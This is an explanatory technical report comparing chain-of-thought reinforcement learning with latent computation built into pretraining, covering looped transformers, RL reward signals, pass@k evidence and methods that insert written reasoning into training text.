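# Latent computation learned in pretraining as an alternative to chain-of-thought training

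## How do language models spend computation, in training and when answering?

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal numbers, without writing the steps down as text. Latent reasoning and chain of thought are the two main ways to give a model more computation for a hard question. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its working before its answer, and its developers train it to write working that leads to correct answers. Most reasoning models use chain of thought. Some researchers now propose moving at least part of the reasoning into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by having the model compute for longer before it predicts each word.

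### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. It then passes the hidden states through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block changes each token's state separately. After the last layer, an output step turns the latest token's hidden state into a probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that it comes next. One run through the layers and the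 output step is called a forward pass. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Training adjusts numbers called the model's parameters, or weights. In the standard layout that Kaplan and colleagues describe, each layer has about 12 × d² parameters, where d is the length of the hidden state (the model's width). A model with 20 layers and a width of 2,048 therefore has about 1 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

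### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in a large body of text. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. Training then slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the average penalty. Kaplan and colleagues found that this average falls predictably with scale. When data and training time are not the limit, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the average penalty by about 0.95. This finding encouraged developers to build ever larger models.

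Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is a little blurred because developers now often add a "mid-training" stage, which keeps the pretraining objective but uses more specialized data (Raschka, 2025, *The State Of LLMs 2025*).

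### Fixed work per token, and the way round it

An ordinary transformer runs every token through the same stack of layers. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses as many layers on "what's 2+2" as on a 30-by-30 maze. Developers can add layers, but this increases the computation for every token, easy or hard.

The limit matters most for problems whose steps depend on one another. Within a forward pass, a layer can use what lower layers computed, for this token and earlier ones, but lower layers cannot use what higher layers computed. If each step of a problem needs the result of the step before, a 20-layer model has at most 20 layers in which to carry out the steps in order. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls how far a model can get in a single forward pass its "depth", and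 observes that even today's frontier models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass.

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. To multiply 37 × 46, it may first write that 37 × 40 is 1,480. Those tokens are now part of the text, so they enter the next forward pass at the bottom layer, and every layer is available for the next step. The model then writes that 37 × 6 is 222 and only has to add the two results to get 1,702. Each token takes the same amount of computation as before, but the model runs many more forward passes, and each can build on the finished results of earlier ones.

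Researchers first got this effect by prompting models to write out their working. According to Ge and Liao's rough figures, adding a phrase such as "let me think step by step" raised accuracy on math problems from around 20 percent to over 80 percent. Models can also be trained to write out their working better.

### Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the two standard methods of chain-of-thought training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked solutions by raising the probability of each token in an expert's reasoning and final answer. A person or another model must supply that reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it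 is not, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known account of the second method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company took a pretrained model, skipped the imitation stage and sampled 16 attempts at each question. The score used for learning is an attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The problems therefore have to be ones the model sometimes solves, which is one reason the quality of the pretrained model matters so much. Two other terms in the objective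 keep any single update from changing the model too much.

The model earned a second reward, weighted equally with the one for correct answers, for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but the training did not specify how it should reason. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The chains of thought grew longer during training, with more checking and more changes of approach. When the researchers raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run, both length and accuracy jumped. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote chains that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples to imitate at the start and a reward for keeping to one language, though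 that reward slightly reduced performance.

The checker scores only the answer, so it can reward a chain of thought that had little effect on that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its chain and how verifiable the chain is. On tasks where both measures were low at the end of training, training without written reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training with it, so the gains from this kind of training do not always come from writing out the reasoning.

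The method quickly became standard. OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of AIME problems with one attempt each, against 12 percent for the company's earlier GPT-4o. DeepSeek's paper made a version of the method public in January 2025. The extra training was also cheap, given a good pretrained model. Raschka cites an estimate of 294,000 dollars for it, against about 5 million for the underlying model. Raschka writes that essentially every major developer then released a reasoning variant. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the method the "de facto new major stage" of training. In a longer extract on Willison's site, Karpathy also thought the method had taken up computation originally meant for pretraining, so models in 2025 were similar in size but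 had much longer reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI also showed that o1's accuracy rose with test-time computation, the computation a trained model uses while answering. The chart showed computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor. A model can use more test-time computation by writing a longer chain of thought or by sampling many separate answers. Taking a vote among 64 answers raised o1's accuracy from 74 to 83 percent, and picking the best of 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent.

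### Counting the operations

These ways of spending computation are usually compared by counting arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, and the extra 4 come from the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two of equal size in the backward pass. One computes how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other computes how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is then used to work out how to change the weights in the layer below.

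With N parameters and D tokens, then:

- training costs about 6 × N × D operations
- answering costs about 2 × N × D operations

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same calculation, counting only the parameters active for each token. That refinement matters for many current models, which use only part of the network for each token.

When answering, the 1-billion-parameter model uses 2 billion operations per token, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, at one pass each, takes 2 trillion operations. If the same model wrote only 250 tokens but ran its layers four times for each, as a looped model does, it would use 250 × 4 × 2 billion operations, which is also 2 trillion. By this count, four passes over one token take as much computation as one pass over each of four tokens.

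Pretraining this model on 1 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²¹ operations, as many as it would use to generate 3 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning takes roughly 2 operations per parameter to generate each token of an attempt and 6 more to learn from it.

### What the count leaves out

Two computations that use the same number of operations can differ in how much of the work must happen in sequence. For example, a third way to use 2 trillion operations is to keep the 20 layers but double the width, which gives about 4 billion parameters, and write 250 tokens with one pass each.

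| Arrangement | Tokens written | Operations | Layers run in sequence | Parameters to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, one pass per token | 1,000 | 2 trillion | 20,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 billion parameters, four passes per token | 250 | 2 trillion | 20,000 | 1 billion |
| 4 billion parameters, one pass per token | 250 | 2 trillion | 5,000 | 4 billion |

The wider model does more computation at each layer but has only a quarter as many successive layers. Having fewer layers could be decisive when a problem's steps depend on one another, though the extra parameters may be more useful than depth for recalling a fact.

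Speed also depends on whether tokens have to be processed in sequence. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the hardware can process all its tokens in parallel (Gschwind, 2025, *AI: It's All About Inference Now*). When a model answers a question or writes attempts during reinforcement learning, it has to finish each token before it can start the next.

When a language model answers, moving data often takes longer than arithmetic. In the simplest case that *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) analyzes, the time per token is the longer of the time to read the parameters from memory and the time to do the arithmetic. In round numbers, a chip might read 2 trillion bytes and perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At two bytes per parameter, it would read the 1-billion-parameter model in a thousandth of a second and do the arithmetic for one token in a five-hundredth of that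 time. The operator would have to serve about 500 requests together before the two times matched. For models spread over several chips, Erdil adds a communication delay at every layer, so extra passes through the layers make each token take longer, however fast the arithmetic is.

The factors of 2 and 6 leave out attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, attention adds about 4 percent to the computation in the 1,000-token example, which is small enough to neglect. At 32,768 tokens, the first length limit in DeepSeek's run, attention in a model this narrow would take more computation than everything else combined. Wider models reach that point at longer contexts. How To Scale Your Model puts it at about eight times the width, or some 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. Writing fewer tokens therefore also saves some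 attention computation that the simple count misses.

They may also save memory. A transformer avoids recomputing earlier tokens by storing values for each of them at every layer, in what is called the key-value cache. For a mid-sized model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and 8,000 tokens of context, this cache takes up 8 gigabytes, according to the same chapter. A chain of 250 tokens needs a quarter of the cache of a chain of 1,000 if the four passes share their stored values, but there is no saving if each pass keeps its own.

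### Written tokens or internal passes

Many tokens in written reasoning are there for grammar, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Beyond Language*. This is inefficient, because a word like "so" or "the" gets the same full pass through the model as the number that determines the answer. However, people can read written reasoning and watch for misbehavior. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that chain-of-thought training puts off reasoning until post-training and so makes poor use of the pretraining data, which is most of the text a model trains on. They instead run the same layers several times per token from the start of pretraining. Counting operations can't settle which approach is better, because a pass counts the same whether it produces another written token or repeats the layers internally. It is still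 unknown whether extra computation requires extra written tokens or whether pretraining can teach a model to do the work internally.

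## Why build reasoning into pretraining instead of adding it afterwards?

Zhu and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought training starts too late and underuses the pretraining text. They base this on claims about how much data each stage uses, how much a model learns from each token, and what kind of computation it is trained to perform.

### Data, feedback and practice

Zhu and colleagues pretrained their looped model, Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. When they later tried reinforcement learning, they used a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model also writes its own text during reinforcement learning, which narrows the gap in tokens. Sixteen attempts of 8,000 tokens at each problem come to about 2 billion tokens, but the only outside data is the 17,000 questions and their answers. Ouro's imitation stage falls between the two, with 8.3 million examples.

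A right-or-wrong reward also gives the model much less feedback per token than pretraining does. The reward carries at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. Even a full bit, spread over a chain of 10,000 tokens, is a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. In pretraining, if the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, each token carries 2 bits, or 20,000 over the same length. This comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because many of those bits concern wording and facts unrelated to reasoning. Still, pretraining penalizes the model at the exact token it got wrong, whereas a single reward applies to the whole chain.

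Reinforcement learning provides even less signal on hard problems. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success 98 percent of the time, and so provide no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems that provide no signal are the ones at the limit of the model's ability, where it most needs to learn something new.

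Building reasoning into pretraining also gives a model practice at the extra computation it will use later. A model pretrained with one pass per token may later run thousands of passes before it answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that developers who know how much computation they will spend on answers should pretrain differently. It searches for the best combination of model size, amount of text and number of sampled answers, given separate compute budgets for training and answering. Smaller models trained on more text do better, because a small model can make more attempts with the same computation. Developers can apply this finding to an ordinary transformer, so it is a reason to plan for test-time computation but not specifically a reason to loop.

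*Pretraining LLM with Latent Thoughts in Continuous Space* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a model can learn to use extra computation from ordinary text. Before predicting each token, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as an extra input, called a continuous thought. The researchers pretrained it on 300 billion tokens of general text, with no worked solutions and no reinforcement learning. With 1.4 billion parameters, it averaged 58.5 percent on nine standard tasks, against 57.3 percent for an ordinary model with twice the parameters and about the same computation per answer. However, training took more computation, because each batch needed several passes over a sequence of double length. The tasks were also short, such as completing a sentence or answering a school science question.

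### Reasoning as an unobserved variable

The approaches look less different once they are written as one formula. Let x be the question, y the answer and z the reasoning in between. The training data contain x and y but not z, so the probability of the answer is a sum over every possible line of reasoning:

log p(y | x) = log Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Suppose a model can write only two chains of thought. It writes chain A 80 percent of the time and then answers correctly with probability 0.1. It writes chain B 20 percent of the time and then answers correctly with probability 0.9. Its overall probability of answering correctly is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) derives the gradient of the logarithm of this probability, which weights each chain by its probability given the correct answer. Chain B gets 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 percent, of the weight,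 although the model writes it only 20 percent of the time.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 tokens, so no one can compute the exact sum over all of them. Training methods differ in how they get around this.

Reinforcement learning on written chains samples chains and rewards those that end in the right answer. The average reward is the success rate, p = p(y | x), rather than its logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that maximizing this reward is a first-order approximation to maximizing log p. The full expansion is log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …], and standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. This reduces the emphasis on hard problems. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so maximizing log p gives a problem with a 1 percent success rate 50 times the weight of one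 with a 50 percent rate, while average reward weights them equally. DeepSeek divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the ratio about 5.

*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats the same training as alternating between estimating which chains best account for success and training the model to write them. For answers that no program can check, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) averages log p(y | x, z) over sampled chains. This average never exceeds the true value, log p(y | x). In the two-chain example, the average is −1.86 and the true value is −1.35. The two are equal only if knowing the answer would not change which chains are likely.

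**Written thoughts in pretraining** apply the same formula to ordinary documents. Here x is the text so far, y is the text that follows, and z is a passage the model writes to itself in between. Every document supplies its own y, so training doesn't require a collection of checked problems, but the model still has to sample z at many points in the text.

**Loops in hidden states** fit less well because the model computes the hidden state after each loop from x by fixed arithmetic. For given parameters, only one z is possible, so the sum has a single term. This helps training because the exact gradient runs back through every loop without any sampling. But a second run on the same text produces the same hidden states, so training can't try different hidden reasoning and reinforce whatever happens to work. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the hidden states to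 vary them. *ReGuLaR* (2026) has the model sample each hidden reasoning state from a learned distribution, and trains it with a lower bound of the same family as the average above.

Ouro does have one unobserved variable, the loop at which it stops. Its objective weights the penalty after each loop by the probability of stopping there. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an average of logarithms rather than the logarithm of the sum. If A and B in the example were two stopping points instead of two chains, Ouro's penalty would be 1.86, not 1.35. A good prediction at one loop therefore makes up less for a bad one at another, so the model has to predict well at each likely stopping point.

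### When the model learns z, and what z is made of

Zeng and colleagues sort earlier methods by training data and by where the extra computation happens. Among these, Quiet-STaR uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write short rationales between the tokens of ordinary text. Coconut fine-tunes a model on worked solutions to replace the written steps with continuous thoughts. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers the fourth combination, adding loops to a finished model.

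| | Reasoning in words | Reasoning in hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from general text, as in pretraining | Quiet-STaR | Ouro; Zeng and colleagues |
| Learned afterwards | OpenAI's o1; DeepSeek-R1 | Coconut; *ReGuLaR*; You and colleagues |

If developers can add hidden reasoning afterwards, they have less reason to build it into pretraining. You et al. gave one pretrained model of 1.7 billion parameters the same post-training with and without loops. On recent AIME contests, the standard looped designs gained 2.1 to 2.3 points with each doubling of computation, against 1.8 for the ordinary model, but they scored lower than it at equal computation. The researchers overcame the handicap of adding loops late by training a version to loop only on tokens that benefit. At equal computation, this version scored about 3.4 points above the ordinary model's best score.

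### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The case for pretraining would be much stronger if reinforcement learning could only bring out what the pretrained model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems it solved at least once in k attempts. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained base models they started from caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

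With many attempts, a model has more chances to guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers also read the chains of thought. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved at least once, 24 of 25 had at least one sound chain.

Newer work on small models has found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues reported in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) that training a 4-billion-parameter model raised its one-attempt accuracy on AIME problems from 10.3 to 19.8 percent. With 256 attempts, the two versions scored about the same, 61.6 percent before training and 61.4 percent after.

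They also investigated where the gain comes from. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens, recovered 90.5 percent of the one-attempt gain, and nearly doubled the length of responses. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places made it worse, so the benefit depends on choosing the right moment.

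The best-known reply is *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025). As Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) summarize it in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, long enough reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this idea in a setting they could fully inspect. They pretrained a small model on single rewriting steps, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

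The model solved the hard problems by merging steps. After learning to turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it began to turn "bae" straight into "a". This procedure was new, but it combined rules the model had already learned. The hard problems followed the same rules as the easy ones and were hard only because the step-by-step solution did not fit into 256 tokens.

The evidence from tool use is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 test questions, the trained model solved 5 that the base model missed in 64 attempts, and failed 1 that the base model had solved. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. Performance did not change overall on mathematics without tools, which was not in the training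 set.

Both camps may be right about different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 within that range, but training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved it on harder problems by up to 42 percent. For problems in an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed when 0 or 0.1 percent of pretraining examples came from that setting, and worked at 1 percent.

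*Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain subproblems only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains, not just the separate skills. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that supplied the missing examples. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. When they began each of three rounds by showing each model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near its limit, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models.

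So reinforcement learning can add abilities, but mostly by combining and extending what earlier training supplied. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of training, so they do not establish a limit on what a leading lab could get from a much longer run. Bringing out an existing ability is also valuable. Doubling one-attempt accuracy helps a lot when someone needs one correct answer, and a correct answer among 256 attempts is of little use without a way to recognize it.

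The dispute also bears more on the importance of earlier training than on hidden states. A developer could supply the missing parts by adding more worked mathematics to the training data, without using loops. In the arithmetic experiments, adding a mid-training stage before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems, with the same total computation.

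### Does ordinary text reward long search?

A more serious problem for the argument is that predicting most text may not require long reasoning. Writers record their conclusions and leave out most of the search that led to them. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and by the time it reaches "therefore n = 7", the 7 follows in one short step from the lines above. A model could become very good at predicting such text without learning to carry out a long search.

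You et al. measured how much an extra loop helped each token. In their version of Ouro's design, a second loop changed the loss by no more than 0.001 on 52.3 percent of tokens, raised it by more than that on 21.7 percent, and lowered it by more than that on only about a quarter. In a design that repeats only the middle layers, about half of the tokens improved by that much. The test text was mostly worked solutions in mathematics and code, where one might expect extra computation to help most. However, both models had their loops added after pretraining, and a model that had looped from the beginning might use them better.

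A benefit on few tokens can still matter. In the AIME experiments, 4 percent of the tokens accounted for most of the difference between the two models. But pretraining averages the penalty over all tokens. If one token in 1,000 requires long computation, and learning to do it cuts the penalty there from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.004, and many easier improvements would lower it more. Tang and colleagues respond by training only on tokens where the model is uncertain. This helps, but a model can be just as uncertain about tokens that no amount of computation would reveal, such as a character's name.

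Latent computation is also limited in length. Zhu and colleagues started pretraining with eight loops but cut them to four because training became unstable. With four loops, the smaller Ouro's 24 layers give 96 layers in sequence per token. If the same model writes 10,000 tokens, it applies 960,000 layers in sequence. Four loops can make each step more powerful, but they cannot carry out a search with thousands of dependent steps. Zhu and colleagues later trained Ouro to write out its reasoning for hard mathematics and science problems.

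Pretraining can be worthwhile even if it does not teach the model the whole search. If it raised the success rate on a hard problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success would rise from 1.6 to 28 percent, giving reinforcement learning far more successes to learn from. Ouro has not yet shown this benefit. Its reinforcement learning runs brought no significant gain. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to software that could not handle a varying number of loops and partly to the 8.3 million examples the model had already been trained to imitate, which may have left little room for improvement.

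## Can pretraining teach a model to reason in words?

Looped models both move reasoning into pretraining and put it in hidden states. If most of the benefit comes from starting earlier, a model could get it by learning to reason in words during pretraining, and people could still read the reasoning. Since 2024, researchers have tried this either by rewarding models for writing thoughts that help predict ordinary text or by adding written reasoning to the text before training.

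### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) continued training the pretrained model Mistral 7B on web text. After every token, the model generates short thoughts between learned start and end markers. A small added network sets how much weight to give the predictions made with and without the thought, because at first the thoughts mostly make the predictions worse. A thought's reward is the log-probability of the next few real tokens after it, minus the average of this value over the thoughts sampled at the same position.

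Accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, though the model wasn't trained on either test. Longer thoughts helped more. Prediction improved mostly on difficult tokens, much as an extra loop helped only a minority of tokens in experiments by You and colleagues.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason at length before predicting how a text continues. The model scores 1 if its prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The researchers sampled eight attempts at each position and used a small model to skip positions where the next token was easy to predict.

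"Reinforcement Pre-Training" started with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that could already reason in writing, and trained it on 4,428 competition math problems with solutions, so it was not pretraining in the usual sense. Before this training, the model predicted the hardest tokens correctly 1.4 percent of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 20.4 percent when it predicted them directly. Training raised its accuracy with reasoning to 23.8 percent, about 3 points above the original model's direct predictions, but it had to write a whole chain of thought for each token.

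### A reward for information gained

At NVIDIA, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought for how much it raises the probability of the real next token:

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here c is the thought, x is the token that actually comes next, and p is the model's prediction after the thought. The baseline p̄ comes from a copy of the model that predicts without a thought. After each step, the copy's weights are set to a weighted average of their old values (99.9 percent) and the current model's weights (0.1 percent). If the copy were frozen, the model would drift too far from it for the comparison to be useful, and a copy that always matched the model would push the reward toward zero.

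Suppose the copy gives the right token a probability of 0.20, and the model samples four thoughts:

| Thought | Probability of the right token | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +0.69 | +1.08 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.22 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | +0.16 |
| D | 0.05 | −1.39 | −1.69 |

The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. It is the difference between a thought's reward and the group's average of −0.12, multiplied by 4/3 to correct for including each thought in its own average. Thought C did nothing for the prediction but becomes slightly more likely, because thought D was harmful enough to pull the average below zero. Under Dong and colleagues' scheme, thought A would receive a reward only if the model's final guess was right, so it could double the probability of the correct token and still receive nothing.

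Averaged over the data, this reward equals the reduction in the ordinary pretraining penalty. It is a lower bound on the improvement from averaging the model's predictions over all possible thoughts. This follows from the same inequality that made −1.86 lower than −1.35 in the two-chain example. Tang and colleagues adapted the reward to hidden loops.

### Does the gain last through post-training?

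Each group gave its models and the comparison models the same post-training. The table shows the lead over the comparison models in average benchmark score, in percentage points. Each row uses its own set of benchmarks.

| Method and model | Comparison model | Lead before post-training | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP, 1.7 billion parameters | Ordinary training on the same 1 billion tokens | 5.2 | 2.6 |
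| RLP, 12 billion parameters | Ordinary training on about 200 billion more tokens | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training, 14 billion parameters | The starting model | 5.1 | 5.6 |

RLP's lead halved after post-training in the smaller model and shrank by 85 percent in the larger one, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with post-training. Much of the original 18.5-point lead probably came from learning to give a usable answer, which post-training teaches anyway. An earlier checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model scored only 11.6 percent on MMLU, a four-choice test where guessing yields 25 percent, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. RLP raised that checkpoint's math average from 21.9 to 50.1 percent, but its MMLU score only to 13.1 percent.

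The remaining lead was also uneven. The fully trained 12-billion-parameter RLP model averaged 64.8 percent on science questions over four sampled runs, below the comparison model's 66.9. Still, an overall lead of 2.8 points is notable because the comparison model was trained on so much more text.

Dong and colleagues' lead did persist after post-training, but they used only 256 problems for post-training and 200 for testing, so the 5.6-point lead is about 11 questions. They also trained the starting model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, which lowered its score from 51.2 to 10.7 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 13.0 percent. This is a reason not to train a finished reasoning model on terse solutions, but it is weak evidence about a model still in pretraining.

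Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the two rewards on the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model, with the same number of rewarded tokens. RLP averaged 42.9 percent and Reinforcement Pre-Training averaged 35.7 percent. The finer-grained reward therefore seems to work better for models that cannot yet reason well, though RLP's developers ran the comparison.

### Adding reasoning to the training text

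Developers can instead have a model write out the reasoning that writers omit, once, then insert it into the documents and pretrain on the result in the ordinary way. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They showed GPT-4o-mini a passage and its continuation and asked for the background knowledge and steps that connect them. These "latent thoughts" are ordinary text, not hidden states.

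They then continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a limited set of mathematical web pages. The model scored 25.4 percent on MATH, a set of contest problems, compared with 5.7 percent when trained on the raw pages. Rewriting the pages in the style of a chain of thought gave 19.4 percent, so tidier, more explicit text accounted for much of the gain but not all.

Ruan and colleagues also had the model improve its own thoughts. In training, they sometimes put a thought before its passage, which teaches the model to use thoughts, and sometimes after it, which teaches the model to infer them. The trained model then writes several candidate thoughts for each passage, and the procedure gives more weight to those that best account for the text, as it did when chain B received 69 percent in the earlier example. After a small amount of initial supervision, performance improved over three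 rounds without further help from a stronger model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, tested adding reasoning to the training text from the start of pretraining. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary documents and the other on documents followed by an expert-style analysis written by another model, Qwen3-8B. Because the analyses took up so many of the second model's tokens, the first model was trained on about three times as many documents.

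| Test | Ordinary text | Text with added reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five tests, after pretraining | 26.2 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K, after pretraining | 19.2 | 50.1 |
| MATH-500, after fine-tuning | 33.8 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2024, after fine-tuning | 1.0 | 35.2 |

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models in the same way, training them to imitate 2 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a very large gap remained between them. They did not follow this with reinforcement learning, so the ordinary model might have caught up somewhat with more post-training.

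### Earlier reasoning or a better teacher?

Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model, so the model trained on its analyses learned to imitate a trained reasoner throughout pretraining, while the ordinary model began only at fine-tuning. The experiment could therefore be described as chain-of-thought training done earlier and on a much larger scale. It is good evidence that early written reasoning helps, but weaker evidence that ordinary documents contain reasoning a model could discover by itself.

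A stronger teacher model did not always give better results. Wang and colleagues trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of augmented text before fine-tuning it. The model scored 17.7 percent on AIME 2024 when the analyses in that text came from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, and 11.7 percent when they came from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. But both teachers had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so Ruan and colleagues' repeated rounds are better evidence that a model can extract more from text without a strong teacher, though only for a small model and mathematical pages.

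In *REER-PT*, Que, Shi and colleagues (2026) add text more selectively. They choose about one sentence per 1,000 tokens that is hard to predict but possible to infer from the preceding text. A model drafts a note, typically 500 to 1,000 words long, to go before the sentence, then revises it to lower the perplexity of the text that follows. The researchers discard notes that give away the continuation or fail to make it easier to predict. The added notes expanded the data from 23 billion tokens to 42 billion. A model with 680 million parameters gained up to 2.07 points on several benchmarks, far less than Wang and colleagues' model. It was less than a tenth the size of that model, and the notes read like textbook explanations instead of the long working of a reasoning model.

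*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that inserted thoughts, averaging 424 tokens, lowered the penalty on unseen text more than rephrasing the documents did. It raises the same concern about learning from a more powerful writer. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) combines the two approaches. A strong model first inserts reasoning into documents for the new model to imitate. The new model then writes its own thoughts, and a judge model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

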